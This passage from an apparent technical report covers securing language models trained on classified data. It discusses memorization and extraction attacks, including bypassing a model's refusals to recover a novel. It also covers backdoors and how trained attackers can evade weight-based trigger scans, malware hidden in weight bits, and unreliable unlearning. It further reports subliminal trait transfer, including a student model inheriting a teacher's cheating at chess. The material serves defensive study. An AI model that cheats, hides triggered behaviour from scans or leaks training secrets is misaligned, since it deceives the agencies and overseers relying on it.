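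In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. That year, Carlini's group found that memorization also rises with model size and with the length of the opening text the attacker supplies. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could reproduce at least 1% of its training data.

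Training a model to be a polite assistant can hide memorized text without removing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced training data instead. The team collected more than 10,000 passages of this data for about $200.

Later tests on books recovered far more. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, could continue short excerpts from the first Harry Potter novel. For 42% of the book, the model had a better than 50% chance of producing the next 50 tokens (fragments of words) exactly. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token.

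In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from commercial models, which have additional safeguards. They recovered about 77% of it nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after they bypassed its refusals, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. All of these models now have successors, whose safeguards may be better, but the experiment showed that a commercial model's weights can contain nearly a whole book despite its safeguards.

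A famous novel is an extreme case because it is copied and quoted so widely online. A model would probably retain much less of a single classified cable. But engineers often run through a small specialized collection several times during training, and Segal and colleagues found that exposure generally increased with more passes. Military documents also repeat facts. The date of an operation may appear in orders, briefings, logistics tables and summaries, and software that deletes exact duplicates would keep them all because their text differs. An insider may need only the date, which the model could reveal without reproducing a sentence from any report.

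### Why differential privacy does not fit

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two collections that differ in one document, *T* is a training procedure that includes some randomness, and *S* is any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[*T*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*T*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

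where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. In plain terms, someone who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether any particular document was in the training data. Engineers usually achieve this by limiting how far each document can move the weights and adding random noise to every step.

Differential privacy is useful for hospital records, where one patient's diagnosis may appear in one file, but its guarantee weakens quickly when a secret recurs. If *k* documents contain the same secret, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.5, removing one document can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65 (ignoring δ). If an operation's code name appears in 40 documents, the factor for removing all 40 is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

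Engineers could instead treat a whole compartment as one record. They would then need to add enough noise to hide the compartment's entire effect on the model. Segal and colleagues cite experiments in which protecting a set of documents on one topic this way made models too inaccurate to be practical.

They also compared their method with SUBMIX, an earlier method based on differential privacy, which they tuned to have comparable accuracy on the film reviews. An attacker tried to tell real secrets (actors' names and distinctive ingredients) from decoys, in a test where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. SUBMIX gave little protection. The attacker scored 0.76 on the recipes and 0.80 on the films against SUBMIX, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against a model with no protection.

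Differential privacy treats individual records as private and general patterns as safe to learn. Alabdulkareem and colleagues object that in a restricted collection the patterns are secret too. Forty reports might each describe one ship's fuel purchases, and the secret might be that the whole fleet is preparing to sail. Differential privacy also produces one model for everybody, so if the noise hides a compartment's contents from outsiders, it hides them equally from the people admitted to the compartment, for whom the agency trained the model.

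### One model for each set of permissions

The simplest way to keep classified information separate is to train separate models. This works fairly well for classification levels, because a person cleared for Top Secret may also read Secret documents. An agency could train one model on its Secret documents and another on both its Secret and Top Secret documents.

A person may be admitted to any combination of compartments, because compartments are not ranked as classification levels are. With two compartments, a person may be admitted to neither, to A, to B, or to both, which makes four possibilities. Each additional compartment doubles the number, so *n* compartments allow 2ⁿ combinations. Ten allow 1,024, and 20 allow more than a million. An agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold, but each new admission could create another. Whenever a compartment's documents changed,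 engineers would also have to retrain every model that included that compartment.

If an agency instead trained one model per compartment, it would need only ten, but each would be trained on few documents. Segal and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance, using 10 types of recipe and 50 films in place of compartments. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Separate models scored 27.87 on recipes and 54.18 on film reviews, while one model trained on everything scored 15.61 and 41.55. The researchers used OpenAI's first GPT, a 2018 model with only 117 million weights, because newer models might already have been trained on text about the films and recipes. The gap would probably be smaller for a current commercial model, which already writes well before it is trained on classified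 data.

### Switchable add-ons

Engineers train one low-rank add-on on each compartment's documents. When an analyst logs in, the software loads only the add-ons for her compartments. An agency with ten compartments trains only ten add-ons, which can be combined to give 1,024 possible models. If each add-on is 1/128 the size of the weights it adjusts, all ten take up less than 8% of the original model's space.

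*AdapterSwap* (2024), by William Fleshman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, applies this idea to collections that change. When someone withdraws a document, engineers retrain only the add-on that learned from it. This is much easier than unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds certain information. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), by researchers at Oracle, covers users with several permissions. Engineers can merge the add-ons for the areas a user may see, or train a new add-on on all those areas together. The second option is likely to work better but brings back the problem of too many combinations.

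An analyst without access to the China compartment uses a model that was never trained on a China document, so no prompt can extract one. Alabdulkareem and colleagues stress that this guarantee is certain, whereas differential privacy gives only a probabilistic one. It still depends on administrators loading the right files and on each document being in the right compartment.

Add-ons trained on separate compartments are weak at combining information. For example, one compartment might list an enemy's missile sites and another its fuel deliveries. Someone with access to both might ask which sites received fuel this week. Neither add-on's training data contains enough to answer alone, and nobody has trained the two together.

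SecureLLM tests this problem with three invented databases on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained a separate add-on for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on each database, using up to 100,000 pairs of questions and correct database queries. Training each add-on took less than an hour on one graphics card. The researchers then asked questions about one, two or all three databases.

Summing the add-ons, as earlier methods do, worked badly because each add-on produces output even when a question is unrelated to its subject, and this interferes with the useful output. SecureLLM instead runs the model once with each add-on, keeps the highest score that any add-on gave each possible next token, and chooses the next token using those scores. This suits secrets from unrelated compartments, since usually only one add-on strongly favors particular tokens. A version that compares the add-ons'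 responses inside the model's layers needs less computation but was less accurate.

The researchers scored each query by the number of changes needed to correct it, divided by the size of the correct query, so a perfect score is 0. The table gives the average score for all seven combinations of databases.

| Method | Original wording | Questions reworded by ChatGPT | Disguised column names |
|---|---|---|---|
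| One model trained on each database and every combination (insecure) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| One model trained on all three databases separately (insecure) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| SecureLLM | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Best earlier way of combining add-ons | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.70 |

SecureLLM therefore lost little or nothing compared with a single model that had seen all three databases, but that is a low standard. The single model answered no more than 1.7% of the questions spanning several databases exactly right in the original wording, while the model trained on the combinations answered at least 98%. Alabdulkareem and colleagues did not report how often SecureLLM's queries were exactly right. Its scores on those questions ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, so many of its queries must have contained errors, and one wrong condition can make a query return the wrong answer.

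Llama 2 is a small, old model, and a current one would surely do better. But the comparison shows that an add-on's benefit may not extend beyond its compartment, and analysts admitted to several compartments usually have that access because their work involves connecting the subjects. They could use retrieval to make those connections, since the filter can allow passages from both compartments into one context. Add-ons would then teach the model each subject's vocabulary and conventions, and retrieval would supply the facts.

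The computation needed also rises with the number of compartments a person can access. In SecureLLM's most accurate version, a person admitted to ten compartments needs ten full runs of the model for every token. Compartments may also contradict each other on purpose. Alabdulkareem and colleagues mention collections that contain false information, such as a cover story, to protect a secret in another collection. A model that combines the two could repeat the cover story to someone entitled to know the truth. They suggest giving more weight to the more highly classified add-on but did not test this.

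### Balancing two models

Segal and colleagues propose DOMBA, a method that lets every user benefit from all the documents while making it unlikely that the model will reveal a secret. It relies on two models trained on different secrets.

1. Engineers divide the compartments into two groups and train one model on each.
2. For users admitted to compartment B, they take the model that has not seen B's documents and train a copy of it on them. Both models now know B's secrets, while any secret from another compartment is still in only one of them.
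3. When a B user asks a question, both models assign a probability to every possible next token.
4. The software combines the two sets of probabilities so that a token becomes likely only if both models favor it.

In the last step, the software converts the probability *p*(*t*) of each token *t* to a relative probability, *r*(*t*) = *p*(*t*)/*g*, where *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary. For each token, it takes the smaller of the two relative probabilities, min(*r*₁(*t*), *r*₂(*t*)), and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

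Suppose someone outside the HARBOR compartment types "The exercise will begin in". The first model, trained on HARBOR files, gives "June" a probability of 90%. The second, which was not trained on them, gives it 5%. Assume that both models divide the remaining probability among thousands of other words in almost the same proportions. The combined probability of "June" is then 5%, the smaller of the two values, as if neither model had been trained on HARBOR files.

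An ordinary average would give 47.5%. Taking the smaller of the two raw probabilities for each word and then rescaling would give 33%, because the first model's confidence in "June" leaves less probability for every other word, so rescaling raises the probability of "June".

Segal and colleagues prove that when two models are combined by geometric mean, the relative probability of any token is at most √*m* times what the less-informed model gives it, where *m* is the geometric mean of the gaps between the two models' relative probabilities. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit. If the models agree about most words, *m* is close to 1, and so is the limit. The largest factor the researchers measured was 4.69, compared with 13 billion when the models were combined by an ordinary average.

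The table gives the main results. The last two columns show how well an attacker could tell real secrets from decoys, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Separate model for each topic | 27.87 | 54.18 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
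| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA kept almost all the accuracy of unrestricted training and removed most of the leakage. Its canary scores were 2.88 and 2.44, far below the unprotected model's 14.47 and 28.03 but still above 1. DOMBA limits leakage for each token separately, so small leaks can build up over a phrase. If each token in a five-token name became 4.69 times as likely, the whole name would become more than 2,000 times as likely, although most tokens were far below that maximum.

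The method also fails if both models learn the same secret, so engineers have to put compartments with overlapping secrets in the same group. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can do this because their documents cover diverse topics. It seems harder for an intelligence agency, where one planned operation may appear in the compartments for a region, a weapon and a source of intercepted messages. Each of these may overlap with others until nearly everything belongs in one group. The people best placed to find the overlaps would need access to every compartment.

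Running two models takes about twice the computation of running one. Segal and colleagues suggest training a third model to imitate the combined output, which would restore the speed, but they did not try it. They also did not test users with access to several areas.

### Restricting computation at run time

Another group of methods keeps all the knowledge in one set of weights and switches off part of the model for each user. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, split selected tables of weights into two thinner tables, *W* ≈ *BA*, and order the columns of *B* and the rows of *A* so that the software can use only the first *g* of each:

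*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*_*g* *A*_*g*

Lowering *g* reduces the number of computations the model can perform. This would ruin a normal model, so engineers first train the tables at both the full setting and randomly chosen lower ones. At run time, software chooses a setting for each request without changing the stored weights.

Rauba and colleagues reduced *g* in selected layers of a model with half a billion weights. This lowered its scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. They intended the method mainly for public chatbots, where it might keep dangerous knowledge from most users. They say it is no guarantee by itself, since clever prompts or further training may restore the suppressed abilities.

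In this design, the setting can depend on the wording of the request, for example rising when the model seems uncertain. On a classified network, it would have to depend only on the user's admissions, because otherwise a well-phrased question could give the user access to more of the model.

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) give each user a fixed profile of settings. They put controls in 84 places in Qwen3-1.7B, each with ten settings, which allows 10⁸⁴ profiles. Software searched for profiles that lowered scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking without harming other abilities. The researchers used half the questions for the search and kept the other half for a final test.

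The profiles reduced scores at most half as much on the new questions in the final test as they had during the search, and the hacking profile did not reduce them at all. An agency that tested such a system on the same questions it used to build it would therefore greatly overestimate how well the system works.

The researchers also combined profiles to apply two or three restrictions at once. On new questions, the combinations generally kept the restrictions in place, with no subject regaining more than 2.4 percentage points. Performance on permitted subjects held up less well. Of 92 questions on those subjects that the model answered correctly under each of two profiles alone, it got three wrong when both applied. Vanagas and colleagues prove that this damage has no general limit, because two losses of confidence that are harmless separately can together turn a right answer into a wrong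 one. This matters for compartments because an analyst admitted to one of ten would need nine restrictions at once.

These experiments suppress whole school subjects, and neither team tested whether a profile can hide a particular document. The methods also depend on users seeing only the model's answers. Anyone who copies the weights gets the restricted knowledge too, and Vanagas and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still recover it from the model's last layer.

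The classification rules also apply very differently to these designs. The table applies the high-water mark rule to an analyst who is admitted only to compartment A, in an agency that has trained on data from ten compartments.

| Design | What the stored files contain | Compartments on her answer | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model for each combination of access | One combination in each file | A | One run |
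| An add-on for each compartment | One compartment in each add-on | A | One run for each of her compartments |
| Two balanced models | About half the compartments in each model | All ten | Two runs |
| One model with restricted computation | All ten compartments | All ten | One run |

In the last two designs, the model that writes the answer has learned from every compartment, so the analyst could not lawfully read the answer unless an official with the right authority changed the rule or lowered the label. That official would have to decide, from tests on recipes, whether an attack score of 0.54 is close enough to 0.5, and decide again each time the agency added documents or installed a new model. With separate add-ons, no official has to make this decision, and when a compartment closes, its administrators can destroy one file.

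## Clearing an AI system's files to enter, leave or be destroyed

Deleting one compartment's add-on works only if administrators can find every copy and destroy the data on each device that held one. The existing rules for carrying files between networks and destroying drives suit most of an AI system, because weights, logs and indexes are ordinary files. Judging what a weights file contains is harder, because nobody can read it the way a security officer reads a memo before releasing it.

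### Bringing weights in

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of o3, a reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wanted the model for a supercomputer called Venado. It later moved the whole machine to a classified network, where o3 was running by late August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

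The guards were protecting OpenAI's property, since the weights contained no government secrets when they arrived. The agency receiving the file is concerned that it may contain something harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance on this risk with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. An import that follows the guidance might work like this.

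1. The developer saves the weights in a format that can hold only numbers. Some common formats can also contain code that runs when software opens the file, and attackers have used them to spread malware.
2. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The agency gets the matching public key by a separate route, so that someone who swaps the file cannot also swap the key.
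3. The agency's staff copy the file to an isolated computer outside the classified network, check the signature, scan for malware and test the model.
4. They send the file over a one-way link or carry it across on write-once discs.
5. Software on the classified side computes the hash again. If it matches, staff add that version to a register of approved models and run the tests that need classified examples.

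An attacker could also hide malware in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan. In a one-terabyte file with two bytes per weight, changing the last bit of each weight would make room for 62.5 gigabytes with little effect on the model's answers. The hidden code does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so a numbers-only format and a trusted loading program remove most of the danger. Staff could also overwrite the last bits with random values. This changes the file's hash, so they would have to check the signature first and record the new hash afterward.

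A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. As the Australian guidance points out, it does not reveal earlier changes, so it would not expose an employee who had tampered with the model before its release.

A one-way link, often called a data diode, has a transmitter on the unclassified side, a receiver on the classified side and no path back. At one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send. If the link gets one bit in a trillion wrong, the file will arrive with about eight errors, and even one would change its hash. The receiver cannot request damaged pieces again, so the sender adds spare data that the receiver can use to repair errors. With 25% extra data, the transfer takes about 2.8 hours, which is short compared with the time needed to test a new model.

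Discs are slower but simple, and eight 128-gigabyte discs would hold the file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourages write-once media because data from the classified system cannot be written to them and carried back out. Under the guidelines, a rewritable drive takes on the classification of any more highly classified system it connects to, unless that system is guaranteed to have read-only access. Under an NSA (2019) policy, since reissued, staff had to scan removable media at every use and could use a magnetic or solid-state device for only one transfer.

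### Why scans miss hidden behavior

Scanners can look for malware because it is code, but a behavior trained into a model is spread across billions of ordinary-looking numbers. Testers are very unlikely to guess the phrase that triggers the behavior, so researchers look for traces that the malicious training leaves.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples used to poison them. It extracts that text and searches it for the trigger. The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. The result also covers only backdoors with a fixed output, such as always printing the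 same sentence. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer something more flexible, like undercounting ships whenever a certain port comes up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that most other detectors need the target behavior specified in advance.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested have fewer than half a billion weights each, far fewer than the commercial models agencies use. An attacker who knew about the scan could also defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty for showing the signal the scan looks for, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first in at least one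 of the places the scan examined, but a defender would not know which place to trust.

Monitoring a model while it runs may work better. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether it was about to switch to its hidden behavior. Nobody has shown that they would work against an attacker who trained the model to evade them. The Australian guidance suggests comparing several models on the same problem, which could expose a tampered one but multiplies the cost. An agency should therefore restrict an imported model's actions as it would those of an AI agent that reads hostile documents.

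### Deciding what may leave

Files leave a classified system when an agency wants to share a trained model with an ally, give a contractor practice data or show a developer what went wrong. To approve a cross-domain transfer to a lower network, someone with the right authority has to decide that the content belongs there. Software can check a simple data table against fixed rules, and a trained reviewer can read a page of text. Neither method works for model weights, so each kind of file needs its own decision. Agencies do not appear to have published rules for making these decisions about AI systems, so the table in this section gives cautious defaults.

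| File | What it may contain | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, hash unchanged | Nothing the developer did not put there | Use the developer's own copy outside and destroy this one |
| Add-on trained on secrets, or weights it has been merged into | Text and patterns from the training data | Keep the highest label of the training data |
| The same weights after unlearning | Possibly the same secrets, in a less accessible form | Keep the label |
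| Synthetic data written by the trained model | Visible facts and possibly hidden traits | Keep the label unless an official reviews and releases it |
| Smaller model trained on its output | Whatever passed through that output | Keep the label |
| Vector index and logs | Recoverable source text and users' questions | Keep the highest label of the contents |
| Test scores | Sometimes, what analysts work on | Have an official review them |

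The original weights are easy to clear because running a model doesn't change them, and a matching hash confirms that the file is the same. The drive holding the file may have secrets elsewhere on it, though, so using a copy that never entered the network makes more sense than taking that one out. When staff need to show the developer that its file is intact, they should bring the expected hash into the network and report only whether it matched. If they sent out the hash itself, which is usually 64 random-looking characters, a dishonest insider could replace it with a coded message.

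### Whether unlearning removes a secret

An agency might hope to lower a trained model's classification label by making the model forget classified information. One common method, gradient difference, reverses the usual training on text to be removed while training normally on text the model should keep. Another scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the subject to be removed. The modified model usually stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information may either be gone or still be in the model without appearing in its answers.

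*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights or only makes it harder to access. An unlearning procedure removes the answer to a question only if someone who studies the modified weights can guess that answer no better than someone who has never seen the weights.

To approximate this, they took unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They used three methods to make Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, unlearn all five groups, then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the date of one event does not help in guessing the date of another, so any improvement on the fifth group had to come from information still in the weights. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy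 for facts the model had learned in its main training, which means the methods had mostly hidden those facts instead of removing them.

The result was different for facts added later. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays and then tried three methods of removing them. With two of the methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best. The third method, scrambling the model's activity, left most of the birthdays recoverable. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to show that fine-tuned facts survived too, but its data contained duplicate names with different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that a reviewer's comment led to a correction, which changed the conclusion.

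This matters because agencies would probably add classified data by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger checked that the retraining attack can recover fine-tuned facts. They built a model that knew the birthdays but hid them, which lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the attack quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

Removing invented birthdays from a model is a poor test of whether military files can be removed. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, notes that fine-tuned facts are often isolated and that engineers may remove them by running the fine-tuning in reverse. It found that these facts disappeared much faster than facts from the main training. A planned exercise that appears in orders, fuel tables and briefings is much less isolated than a birthday. Deeb and Roger also warn that a failed attempt to extract information does not prove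 that it is gone.

Newer methods for making a model forget information still have trouble with retraining. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information came back after a few fine-tuning steps. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others when another model judged the answers, but it also suffered when researchers retrained the model once on the forgotten material. The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retraining may have taught the model the facts again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's own method changes the weaker patterns and resisted retraining substantially better on three datasets.

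Unlearning can also reveal a secret. Someone with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare them and reconstruct deleted data, according to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026). In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), an attacker who can only exchange text with the model finds out which questions were targeted for unlearning, because the model behaves oddly on them. If a model released to a Secret network became unusually vague about one airfield, its users would learn that the airfield mattered.

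Unlearning may be a useful extra precaution when a model's users already have the right clearance. It is not a good reason to lower the model's classification label, especially when the agency can go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on classified data.

### What model-written data can pass on

Engineers often use a large "teacher" model's output to train a smaller "student", a process called distillation. An agency might want to distill a model trained on secrets, filter the teacher's output for anything sensitive and release the student.

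*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that an AI system could be cleared by putting it through unlearning and then training a new model to imitate it. The new model, which started from random weights, learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, and fine-tuning could not easily bring those back. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so abilities that don't appear in those outputs may not pass on. Lee and colleagues tested for abilities, including knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, but did not test whether the new model had kept particular documents.

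However, output can pass on more than its visible content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to the animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student asked for its favorite animal might then answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it only when teacher and student came from the same original model.

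Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that traits more complicated than a harmless taste for cats can also pass from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

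Another test used something closer to a secret, a random mathematical rule that the teacher had needed 50,000 examples to learn. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the teacher scored 0.92 and a student trained on its unrelated writing scored 0.38. A simple formula fitted directly to the examples scored 0.27. The student reached 0.38 only when its training included the teacher's probabilities for possible next words. With the text alone, it scored 0.

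Researchers disagree about whether the effect crosses model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two different families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some, using much smaller models and many more combinations of training settings. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every comparison model, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. Across two families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Both results are plausible, since an effect this rare and weak is easy to miss.

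Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies. The random numbers kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. A reviewer looking for suspicious sentences would not notice a slight excess of certain numbers. Testing the student for the teacher's known traits can also fail because, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may acquire a related trait more strongly than the original. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find and block hidden transfer without harming the student's performance on its main task. This method may eventually make bulk review practical, but the paper tested it on planted traits such as animal preferences.

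### Keeping the highest label

Under the cautious rule, anything made from a trained model keeps the highest label and all the compartments of the model's training data. This extends the high-water mark rule to weights and synthetic data. No test can yet show that a file is free of a secret, so the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lower the label.

The rule will overclassify, because a single Top Secret report raises the label of everything derived from the model. No one has shown that a specific fact, such as the date of a landing, can pass through unrelated text; the experiments transferred preferences, habits and an approximate skill.

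I would not, however, treat all of these files alike.

The risk depends on how people will use the file. If a model trained on classified radar images writes 50 practice exercises for recruits, an official can read all 50 and release them, because any hidden statistical pattern in the text matters only if someone trains another model on it. Weights, next-word probabilities and bulk training data should keep their classification labels, but an authorized official could release small amounts of text for people to read.

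Agencies can also limit the cost by training in order of sensitivity. Engineers can train a model first on unclassified images, then on Secret reports and finally on Top Secret ones, saving a copy after each stage. They will then have a model at each level, whereas mixing the data from the start would leave them with only a Top Secret one.

### Destroying drives and clearing memory

The general American guide to sanitizing storage media is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the second revision of Special Publication 800-88, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in September 2025. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88*, it describes three degrees of sanitization. Clearing overwrites the storage that users can reach, purging defeats laboratory recovery, and destroying ruins the device. The revision concentrates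 on how organizations run their sanitization programs. For most techniques, NIST (2025) now refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard their own organization has approved.

NIST still covers cryptographic erasure in detail. If a drive has encrypted everything written to it, an administrator can destroy the key and leave the encrypted data in place. If the key is 256 bits long, someone without it would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Erasing a key takes moments, however large the weights file. The method fails if the drive ever held unencrypted data or if a copy of the key survives in a backup, so the revision includes advice on destroying keys and on keys that an outside system manages.

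The rules are stricter for classified devices. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which binds the agency's own staff and contractors, requires methods that defeat any known recovery technique and leave the device unusable. It does not list cryptographic erasure among its methods for drives. Staff need an administrative decision before they may treat the debris of a destroyed device as unclassified. Australia lets agencies overwrite Secret and Top Secret drives, but the drives keep their classification afterward. Solid-state drives spread data across spare blocks that an overwrite may not reach.

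| Part | What an AI system keeps there | NSA rule | Australian rule for Secret and Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (DRAM), including most accelerator memory | Weights in use, context and cache | Remove all power, including batteries, for an hour | Overwrite and remove power for 10 minutes, with an exception for some Top Secret memory |
| Solid-state drive | Weights, indexes and logs | Shred to approved particles or burn above 500°C | Keeps its label after overwriting |
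| Magnetic hard drive | Logs and backups | Demagnetize and bend the platters, shred, or burn above 670°C | Keeps its label after overwriting |
| DVD or Blu-ray disc | Imported weights | Shred or burn above 600°C | Destroy |

The Australian exception could be expensive for operators of AI systems. Top Secret memory keeps its classification if it stored static data for an extended period, because such memory can change physically and retain a trace of the data. The Australian examples are an encryption key that loads into the same location at every startup and an image that stays on a screen for months. A server that runs one model for months also keeps the same weights in the same part of its accelerators' memory.

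For an ordinary commercial model, the trace would reveal only the developer's weights, because the secrets in the context change constantly. The rule as written makes no exception for static data that is not secret, so an agency might still have to keep or destroy costly chips it could otherwise reuse. The concern is more serious for a model trained on secrets. Accelerator boards may also have small permanent memory chips, which cutting the power does not clear. When staff cannot identify a product's volatile memories, NSA advises asking the manufacturer for a statement that lists them.

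NSA's manual covers only routine disposal and leaves emergencies, such as when an enemy is about to capture a base, to a separate instruction. Cryptographic erasure is most valuable in an emergency, because an administrator can destroy an encryption key much faster than anyone could burn a rack of drives.

### Cleaning up a spill

A spill occurs when classified information turns up on a system not approved for it, such as when an officer pastes a paragraph from a Secret cable into a chatbot on an unclassified network.

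1. The officer stops typing and reports the mistake to a security officer without repeating the text.
2. Administrators block access to the conversation and pause every process that copies logs, including backups, indexing and above all training.
3. Investigators trace the session by its number through every place that keeps a copy, from the cache to the backups, as well as any email or report that used the answer. Searching for the secret phrase itself would put it in more logs.
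4. Staff move one copy to a classified system as evidence, and the office that wrote the cable assesses the damage.
5. Administrators erase the remaining copies and sanitize or destroy the affected devices.
6. If engineers have already trained a model on the log, they withdraw that model and return to a copy saved before the spill.

Step 2 is urgent because it determines whether step 6 is necessary. Replacing a trained model may take weeks, and the agency would also have to find everything derived from it. Step 5 is harder in a commercial data center, where the host may have spread the log across drives that also hold other customers' data. Officials may then have to accept overwriting or cryptographic erasure, depending on how sensitive the cable was.

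### Records the agency must keep

The Federal Records Act generally forbids US federal agencies to destroy official records, including classified ones, except under schedules approved by the National Archives. The Act covers information that documents an agency's work, which could include the questions an officer asked a model before recommending a strike, though routine drafts often have short retention periods. A court case can also require an agency to keep evidence.

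NSA's definition of sanitization, by contrast, includes removing activity logs from a device. Staff can meet both requirements by copying the records to an approved classified archive, checking that the copy is complete and only then destroying the drive. NSA staff must also ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether a device has historical value before disposing of it.

A system that deletes each conversation when the analyst logs off protects secrets but may destroy a record of how she reached her conclusion. Yet an archive of everyone's questions would be an attractive target for spies. After a spill, the log entry containing the classified information may be both a record the agency must keep and a secret it must remove. The agency could meet both requirements by moving the entry to a classified archive and leaving a numbered note in its place.

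When an agency stops using a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, it must also decide whether to keep the weights. The log records the model's answers, but an investigator needs the model itself to test whether different wording would have changed them. The developer, however, will want the agency to destroy its copies. At a minimum, the agency should keep the version's hash, the system prompt, the settings and the retrieved documents with the log. Cleared investigators could then run the question again if the developer has preserved the same version.

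## AI tools that decide what is classified

The filters, label checks and disposal rules all depend on correct labels. If an official marks a report that names an informant as Secret when it should be Top Secret, even a perfect filter will show it to people who should not see it. If the official marks a weather table Top Secret, the filter will hide it from pilots. The Pentagon now plans to use AI to help choose the labels.

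### Who may classify, mark and release

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only certain officials may make it, and under the Obama administration's order each delegation of this authority must identify the holder by name or position. The official must also be able to describe the damage that releasing the information could cause. Officials often record these decisions in a security classification guide, which might list a certain radar's range as Secret for 20 years.

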